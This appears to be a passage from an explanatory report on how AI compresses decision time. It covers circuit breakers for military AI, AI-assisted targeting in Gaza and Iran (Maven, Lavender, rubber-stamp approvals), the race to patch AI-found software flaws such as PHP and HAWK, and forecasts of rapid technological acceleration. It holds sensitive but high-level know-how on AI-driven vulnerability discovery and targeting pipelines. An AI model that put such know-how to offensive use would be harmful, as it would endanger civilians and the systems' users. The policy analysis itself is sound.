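They also point to the flash crash, where they think people made the fall worse by selling. The comparison with war is weaker than it looks, because trading firms that paused their systems in 2010 deprived the market of buyers it needed, while an army that pauses gives its enemy fewer shots to answer. They are more persuasive in their concern that an officer with minutes to judge whether paratroopers are heading for Taiwan can't verify much and may simply accept what the AI recommends. Critics of AI-assisted targeting have raised the same problem.

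### Military equivalents of a circuit breaker

Brown and his co-authors propose a treaty requiring a circuit breaker in every country's military AI. The breaker would measure escalation by the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If these rose too fast, offensive systems on all sides would pause or scale back, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

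The paper acknowledges that no central authority could impose a pause as a stock exchange does, and that an aggressor might learn to stay just below the threshold. Such a measure might also have missed the incident in the strait, which involved one battery and a few ships and lasted less than a minute. Two enemies would have to trust the same count. And a country that expected a pause would want to seize what it could beforehand, as investors may sell ahead of a trading halt.

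Limits on automatic retaliation are more practical, because a country can adopt them alone. Belmark could let its frigate shoot at anything flying towards it, but require approval before the battery fires at another ship. That would remove the first move that kills anyone. But if the attack is real, Ardania's ship can keep directing its drones until someone approves a shot. Such limits might also not last once a war had begun. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that unrestricted submarine warfare troubled many people after the First World War, yet the United States declared it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Still, a limit that holds only in peacetime could prevent a flash war from starting a wider war.

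A hotline is too slow to affect the first minute, but it could affect the next hour. After second 56, Ardania's government still has to decide whether to order wider strikes, and a prompt explanation from Belmark might persuade it not to. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could carry this kind of explanation. Belmark's officials would first need to know why their own systems fired, so those systems would have to keep records that people can read quickly.

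Countries can also exchange information before an incident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Belmark might then have known that Ardanian drones jam any ship that fires, though Ardania may not want to reveal a rule that an enemy could exploit.

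A country can adopt some safety rules without the other side's consent. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, in which experts considered how uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or agreed and then broke them. In the strait, an Ardanian rule to keep drones 5 km from every frigate would probably have prevented the whole exchange.

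An officer can wait more easily if their forces could still respond after being attacked first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to automate dangerously if they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. The same should hold for shore batteries. If Belmark has only one, waiting three minutes could leave it unable to respond, but if it has ten hidden in different places, it would still have nine after losing one. Uncrewed ships could help too, since a government that has lost no sailors is under less pressure to respond at once. But RAND's war game suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better, so a navy that replaces crewed ships with uncrewed ones might be attacked more often.

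## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

If software proposes hundreds of targets a day, the officers who approve them for an air campaign may have only minutes or seconds for each, even though few targets require such a quick decision. A barracks, for example, will still be there the next day. The Hamburg director lost an hour in a similar way, to three other questions from her AI.

### From data to strike

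The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the steps:

1. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels.
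3. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit a target by time, distance and fuel.
4. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

People therefore both check the label and order the strike. Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

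Many targets are much older than the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed sites in Iran that US analysts compiled over decades and military lawyers examined. Reviewers normally recheck each site in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The military mostly uses AI to find targets that are moving or not yet known.

### Lavender

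The best-known account of hurried approvals is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members to find people who resembled them. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. The list of potential targets peaked at about 37,000 people.

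About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were right. The officers said that after this check, they could act on a selection without looking at the intelligence behind it. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and checked only that the target was a man. Other software tracked the men and sent an alert when one came home, and an officer then marked the house for bombing. The army also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. The officers said the limit for a strike on a junior militant was 15 or 20 early in the war.

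If the whole list was as accurate as the sample, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. The number may have been higher. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and people with lower scores were presumably less likely to be militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

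One officer defended the short checks by saying that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant. That is plausible for a list of 37,000 people. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would need about six months to spend an hour on each person, but only about a day to spend 20 seconds on each.

This explanation fits B.'s own workload less well. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. In a ten-hour shift with no other duties, he could have spent up to ten minutes on each. He said his superiors shouted for more targets, and that the short check had become the protocol because Lavender was usually right. The army seems to have decided that longer checks weren't worthwhile, even when an officer had time for them.

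The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. IDF directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and check that it is lawful, and they require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm.

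Both accounts of the approval step could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Requiring someone to examine each target doesn't set a minimum time for the examination. The accounts conflict more directly about what Lavender does. On this point, +972 has evidence besides its anonymous sources. It obtained video and slides of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants.

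Other details are less certain. The 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work. The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time others say the army approved automatic use of the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully test such reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

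### Iran and the figure of 3,000

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The averages below are calculated from US counts of the targets struck.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First week | over 3,000 | 430 |
| First 10 days | over 5,000 | 500 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 460 |
| First 38 days | over 13,000 | 340 |

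The ten-day count comes from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026), and the 13-day count from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

The claim that the United States carried out 3,000 AI-assisted strikes in a week combines a military count of targets with a separate claim about AI's role. On 7 March, CENTCOM announced that its forces had struck more than 3,000 targets in the first week, according to Bernama's *US CENTCOM* (2026). Breaking Defense's *3,000 strikes, 43 ships hit* (2026) gives the same count. Fast Company's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* repeats the number and adds that AI made it possible, but gives no source for the link to AI. The number is fairly reliable as the US military's own count of targets, but it is only an upper limit on the number of AI-assisted strikes. The true figure could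 be close to that limit if Maven handled most of the planning.

The figure for the first day has a similar problem. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets, whereas The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude *suggested* roughly 1,000. The software would have saved officers work that day if it only helped plan strikes on sites that people had selected years earlier, but would have given them more to judge if it suggested a thousand new targets. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military used Maven in Iran, and Albergotti's account suggests that many of the first targets came from the old list.

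In July, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted that list. Any new targets would have had to come from fresh intelligence, where AI plays a larger role and reviewers can't rely on years of earlier checks.

On 11 March Cooper said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that he also said a human always makes the final decision about what to strike and when. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from its work, after the company refused to lift restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was about whether a person decides, but the time that person has to decide depends on the number of targets.

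### The arithmetic of review

If *P* is the number of proposals a day, *R* the number of reviewers and *H* the hours each of them spends reviewing, the average time for one proposal is

60 × *R* × *H* / *P* minutes

CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier maximum of about 100 a day. The table uses an invented number of reviewers, each working ten hours a day.

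| | Proposals per day | Reviewers | Minutes per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Ten times the proposals | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Ten times the proposals and the staff | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

A reviewer can look at the images and read a summary in twelve minutes, but probably can't get an answer from another agency. Twelve minutes is also only an average. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals need an hour each, the other 900 get less than seven minutes each.

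Better software can help people get more done in those minutes. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

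These figures are less reassuring together than separately. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who never had to collect data would do a third as much. Although each of them could do 33 times as much analysis as before, each target would get a third of the human attention it used to. Cukor's percentages are rough and may not describe that cell, and Maven does some of the analysis itself. But AI gives reviewers more time for each target only if their commanders don't use the time saved to cut staff or strike more targets.

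### Whether speed helps

Speed can protect an army's own forces. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away while a reviewer is still reading, and the missile may kill soldiers or civilians on the reviewer's side. Speed can also help against fixed targets. US officials cited by Klare said, in effect, that repeated strikes kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. But this second benefit seldom depends on approving a strike on a particular building today rather than tomorrow.

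AI could also improve the decisions themselves. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If software clears the easy cases quickly, reviewers can spend longer on the hard ones, provided they can tell which cases are hard.

Critics doubt that reviewers will use the approval step in this way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks the time for review has become so short that mistakes are inevitable. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worries that approval could become a formality because people rely on the machine's output, a tendency researchers have also studied in experiments. The rejection rate would be a useful test. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

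Haste alone does not explain the worst known mistake of the Iran campaign. On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. The Decoder reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office, the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target.

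Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, and argued that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Other reports attribute the strike to too much reliance on AI. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. If the account of the database is right, reviewers had years to find the mistake, and another hour with the same outdated record wouldn't have helped. They needed both the time and a reason to check other sources.

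### Ways to protect review time

A cap on proposals per reviewer would keep the time spent on each proposal from shrinking. With a cap of 20 a day, the twenty reviewers in the example could handle 400 proposals and spend half an hour on each. If the software produced 1,000 in a day, the army would have to hire 30 more reviewers or leave 600 for another day. An army can adopt a cap without its enemy's consent, and waiting usually matters little when the target is a building. Mobile launchers would need an exception, which commanders in a hurry might apply too broadly.

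A minimum review time of half an hour has the same effect on the total, but a reviewer can wait out the half hour without checking anything. The minimum would work better with a list of things to check, such as whether recent images differ from old ones.

A second review catches more mistakes only if the second reviewer has different information. If each reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, independently of the other, only 4% get past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, the second review adds almost nothing. A second full review also halves the time available for each review unless the army adds staff.

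The United States has several layers of review, including the lawyers and the final check before a strike, and the school in Minab evidently passed through them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 to nine during 2025. The centre has developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an exercise. A single person can't provide a second opinion on their own work, even if the time saved more than makes up for the lost staff on paper. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would have 36 seconds for each.

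Limits on civilian deaths can also slow an army down. In the US campaign against Islamic State, General Peter Gersten had to ask the head of CENTCOM for permission before a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, which reserved senior officers' time for the gravest cases. In Gaza, B. said, the army at one point lowered its limit from 15 to five, which made attacking really difficult, and then raised it again. An army at war can usually rewrite its own rules, whereas a stock exchange needs a regulator's approval to drop its circuit breaker.

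Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Such checks can't help the people a strike has already killed, but they could show whether a 12-minute review misses more than a two-hour one, and therefore how low a cap should be. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions.

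## The race to patch software flaws found by AI

A programmer who learns of a serious software flaw doesn't know how much time is left to fix it, because an attacker may already have found it. AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and both attackers and defenders can use it.

### From discovery to attack

When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the usual steps are these:

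1. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainers, who are responsible for the software.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it.
3. They release the fix, called a patch, and make the flaw public, which is called disclosure.
4. Each organisation that uses the software tests the patch on its own systems and installs it.

The deadline that matters is when attackers can first use the flaw. This may come before step 1 if they find it themselves. Otherwise it often comes soon after step 3, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version and work out what was wrong. Releasing a patch therefore puts users in more danger until they install it.

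The repair of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, went through all four steps in 2026. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed in 2024 that PHP could corrupt its memory if it ran out at the wrong moment. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Since nobody knew how to turn the problem into an attack, the work stalled and restarted for months.

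On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server. Calif had discovered this using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. After two years without an obvious deadline, the maintainers now had one, but they couldn't know when it would come. They made the fix their top priority and kept the flaw secret for ten weeks while they and their partners prepared.

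Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif leaked the secret two days before the planned release by mistakenly publishing a video of its attack working. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but couldn't go faster because they were still preparing the fix. The PHP Foundation says Chainguard, a distributor with an advance copy, then published the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it.

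Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protective filters at 3:02 that morning, Greenwich time, and detected some attacks, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). The patch arrived at 13:30. The US National Security Agency urged operators to take unpatched systems offline (Rijo, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*, 2026), and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites.

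### How quickly attacks come

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025, and *The find-fix asymmetry*, a compilation by xm4ch1ne (2026), gives the others.

| Period | Average days from patch to first attack |
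|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative number means that attacks began before the patch existed. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few used long before their patches can lower it a lot. If attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 2 and 10 days after theirs, the average is about −9 days, although two of the three patches came first. So the 2025 figure doesn't mean that patching is usually too late.

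Fifty-eight days of the 70-day fall came by 2023, well before the models that found the PHP flaws. Mandiant also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. *M-Trends 2026* attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures (Kutscher, 2026). AI therefore explains little of the fall up to 2025.

Organisations have meanwhile become slower to install patches. In a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, CyberScoop reports. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. AI doesn't explain the slowdown either, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon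 DBIR*.

*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the same government list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch such a flaw could be exposed to known attacks for more than five weeks. But Rapid7 confirmed attacks on only 146 serious flaws in 2025, about 0.8% of those disclosed, so most patches could safely have waited, although nobody knew which ones.

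AI played a larger role in the events of 2026. Researchers at Wiz, a security firm that found the PHP flaws independently, said that proving the flaws were exploitable took a chain of steps close to the limit of what people could manage, and that AI made this much easier. In November Google reported that criminals were using language models to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix. This shortens the part of the window that begins at step 3. How much it has shortened across all software is still unknown, because the best averages end in 2025.

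A patch can also start a race that lasts only hours. On 28 April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, warned hosting companies of a flaw at 17:05 and released a patch at 21:36. A working attack was public by 19:46 the next day, according to the timeline in rfxn's *cPanel sessionscribe field notes*, so anyone who waited for the patch had 22 hours to test and install it first. Some attackers had been using the flaw before the warning. In total, attackers probably broke into more than 40,000 servers (SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Servers Compromised in Ongoing cPanel Exploitation*).

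AI also takes up maintainers' time with reports that lead nowhere. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort reports, but a team member reads each one and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict, as Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. The team is small and includes volunteers.

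### HAWK, a flaw with no deadline

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software comes from its supposed author. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

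The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack privately in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had at least four weeks to check the result and could safely have taken several more, because nobody had deployed HAWK and an attacker had nothing to gain from being first.

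A similar flaw in a widely used scheme would be much harder to handle, because replacing the scheme would mean changing software and devices all over the world. The current effort to standardise quantum-resistant schemes has already taken nearly a decade. Anthropic says that researchers, governments and industry still need to work out how they would respond. The best time to look for such flaws is therefore before deployment, when a standards body can use AI to search for them without rushing.

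Checking a discovery can take longer than making it. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because researchers could run it from start to finish. But Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That took Claude about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right. If the full cipher had been at risk, people would have had to decide during that month whether to issue a public warning that might be false.

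### The outages of November 2026

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. Suppose an online shop can install a patch today or test it for a day first. Untested, the patch has a 5% chance of causing a failure that costs €40,000, and a day of testing cuts that chance to 1%. Testing therefore saves €1,600 on average. A break-in would cost the shop €500,000. If the chance of one during that day is 1 in 1,000, waiting costs €500 on average, so the shop should test first. Once a working attack is public, the chance might be 1 in 20. Waiting would then cost €25,000 on average, so the shop should install the patch at once.

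These figures are invented, but they show how outages can become common even when everyone decides sensibly. A shop that rightly skips the test for 20 urgent patches a year should expect about one failure. As AI finds more flaws, shops will face more such patches.

A run of outages in November 2026 made this risk a public concern. The Associated Press reporters Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe failures at several large organisations within a week:

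| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | E-mail and workplace tools worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for over four hours | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service | Internal update |
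| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

No evidence linked these outages or showed that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. In a separate incident, a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system.

Only the NSA's outage was reported to be connected to the race to patch flaws found by AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that after the PHP alert, patching had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, because organisations often install patches during maintenance. Installing patches before testing is finished risks failures like this, though the outage came 27 days after the PHP release, so the agency may have had time for some tests. Microsoft's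 defect had gone unnoticed for months, and another day of testing might not have revealed it.

Haste can also leave a flaw only partly fixed. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Users who had promptly installed the October patch had to install another. Another flaw had become public two days after the October release, and a patch took about four weeks (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). During that time, users had no official patch to install, however quickly they decided.

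### Buying time before attackers arrive

Coordinated disclosure is the agreement to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. It gave the PHP maintainers ten weeks they would not have had if Calif had published at once. But secrecy only delays attackers who would have learned of the flaw from the announcement. If an attacker finds the flaw independently, the delay helps them, because they can break into servers while the maintainers are still testing and the servers' owners don't know they need to protect them.

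Maintainers usually can't tell whether attackers have found a flaw that is still secret. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but several teams of defenders had found the same flaw within weeks, and criminals could have found it too. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a given flaw. The chance that they find it during ten weeks of secrecy is then about 5%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the ten-week chance rises to about 40%. Maintainers should therefore agree to keep flaws secret for less time as AI improves, even though this leaves less time for testing.

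Giving some defenders early access to the details of a flaw helps them prepare. Cloudflare's filters were running more than ten hours before the PHP patch came out, and they protected customers who had done nothing. But each organisation that learns the details might leak them. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none of them does is only about 60%. OpenAI has since proposed a plan that favours organisations with a protective role and gives each only the details it needs. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the timetable would be reconsidered under this plan if the flaw leaked or attacks began.

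Once an attacker has found the flaw, early access protects only the few who have it. The maintainers then have to warn the public, even if their patch is half-tested or they have none. Early access still helps more than secrecy would, because defenders who have already prepared filters benefit from them.

Developers can also release a capable model in stages, so that defenders can use it to search their software for flaws before attackers get access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers through its Project Glasswing programme (Miller, 2026, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview*). OpenAI gave open-source projects, including PHP, access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricts, according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. Developers can go further and limit a new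 model's training or internal use, as a later section describes.

Staged release gives defenders only as much time as attackers need to get a comparable model. Zorz writes that OpenAI's plan may leave too little time if widely available tools are close behind the best ones. Defenders can also easily waste that time. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, but the report showing how serious the memory problem was came only in August. Restricting a model also doesn't stop attackers who find flaws without it. Attackers used the cPanel flaw before it was patched, and they didn't need a model to be released first.

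Taking a system offline still works when an attacker has found the flaw independently, as long as the attacker isn't already inside. A website's owner can do it without anyone else's agreement and then test the patch for as long as necessary. The owner loses visitors in the meantime, which a museum can bear more easily than a hospital or a bank.

Automatic patching would instead shorten the time it takes to install patches. OpenAI has sketched a system that would continuously scan the internet for vulnerable computers and either warn their owners or patch the computers itself. It could have protected many sites within hours in October, but a faulty patch would reach all of them before anyone noticed. Installing each patch on a small share of computers first would limit the damage but leave the rest exposed for longer.

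Neither method helps much when nobody is maintaining a system. PHP's October patches covered only versions 8.2 and later, and the security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators that lose administrative access to systems they own or are authorised to manage should be allowed to use a flaw to get back in and patch them. If a server's owner has forgotten it, there may be no one to give permission.

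## A century of technology in ten years

Governments can also run out of time over several years if new technology raises questions faster than they can answer them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI could cause this by speeding up research. To illustrate this, they imagine every discovery, war and political change between 1925 and 2025 happening within ten years.

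### The last century at ten times the speed

In this compressed century, an event that happened *n* years after the start of 1925 would happen *n*/10 years after it. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 moves to October 1928, and the first Moon landing to the middle of 1929.

| | Actual length | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months |
| Discovery of nuclear fission to first atomic test | 6 years 7 months | 8 months |
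| Hiroshima to the Cuban Missile Crisis | 17 years | 21 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| President Kennedy's private deliberations during it | 6½ days | 15 hours |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own arithmetic mostly holds up. They allow about 200 days between fission and the test, where the dates give about 240.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the deliberations. He later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". His remark is about choosing a response, so it is comparable to the last row of the table. The president saw photographs of the missiles on the morning of 16 October and announced a naval blockade on the evening of the 22nd. Many of his advisers had first favoured an air strike. In the compressed century they would have had 15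 hours to change their minds, nine fewer than the 24 that worried Robert Kennedy. He was defending a process he had been part of, but recordings of the meetings confirm that opinion changed considerably during the week.

### Why people would fall behind

If people had also thought and talked ten times faster, the 31 hours would have felt like thirteen days, and the president would presumably have made the same choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but people's thinking, conversation and learning don't. They compare this to a century that runs at its normal speed but in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time.

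Many institutions also keep to a fixed calendar. US presidential terms would still have lasted four years, so Calvin Coolidge, who left office in March 1929, would have led the country through the Second World War, the first use of the atomic bomb and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Faster research wouldn't have made Soviet freighters cross the Atlantic, or workers in Cuba assemble missiles, ten times faster, so the crisis might still have lasted about thirteen days rather than 31 hours. But it would have come 21 months after Hiroshima instead of 17 years, and governments would have had far less time to learn how to live with nuclear weapons. Asymmetric acceleration may therefore shorten the time between crises more than the crises themselves, except where a new technology sets a shorter deadline, as long-range missiles did.

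Fitting a century of technology into ten years would also make decisions pile up, as they did for the Hamburg director on the morning of the storm. Suppose a parliament faces a major new question about technology every two years and needs 18 months to settle each one. It can take them one at a time, with six months to spare after each. At ten times the speed, 50 questions arrive in ten years, and a parliament taking them one at a time settles six. To keep up, it would have to work on seven or eight at once, with the same members and few experts it has now.

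### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not if AI developers keep scaling up and don't agree to slow down. Their argument, which uses trends from early 2025, goes roughly like this:

1. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow developers to run 25 times as many AI researchers each year.
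2. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
3. At some point, AI will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. Total research effort will then grow at close to AI's rate.
4. More research effort produces more technology, though with diminishing returns.

Growing 25-fold in a year is a 2,400% increase, which is 600 times 4%. The example below shows how suddenly this difference would matter, starting from a hypothetical year in which AI contributes a thousandth as much research effort as people do.

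| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 104 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 108 | 62.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,562.5 | 880% |

Someone who looked only at the total in year 1 would see almost nothing unusual, but two years later AI would be doing more than nine-tenths of all research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. This accounts for researchers making the easy discoveries first and getting in each other's way when many work at the same time. They raise the figure to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and efficiency improves more slowly, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is a thousand times the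 increase they estimate is needed.

That margin only helps if the third step is right, because having twenty-five times as many AIs is no use if none of them can choose a good experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades and possibly within one, but they infer this from benchmarks, which mostly consist of short, well-defined tasks. They also think there is a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computer chips. The loop would fizzle out if, for example, the first AI researchers built successors that performed twice as well, but those successors managed only a 1.5-fold improvement.

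### Slow experiments

If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments, making everything else a hundred times faster makes the whole project only 4.8 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires waiting to take less than a tenth of the time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. If half the work isn't coding and can't speed up, faster coding can at most double the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

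MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly even if particle physics made no progress. AI could also reuse old data and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments.

The first reply is convincing about the amount of progress, but that progress would be uneven across fields. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through US or European regulation, so one that entered the process in the third year of the decade would reach patients near the end. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme took 60 hours and needed no laboratory. Governments could therefore face new ways of breaking into computers long before they got the cures that might make the upheaval seem worthwhile. The second reply is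 harder to assess, because nobody has been able to put that much thought into an experiment.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. They expect AI's effects on society to take decades too, however quickly the models improve, so institutions will have time to adapt.

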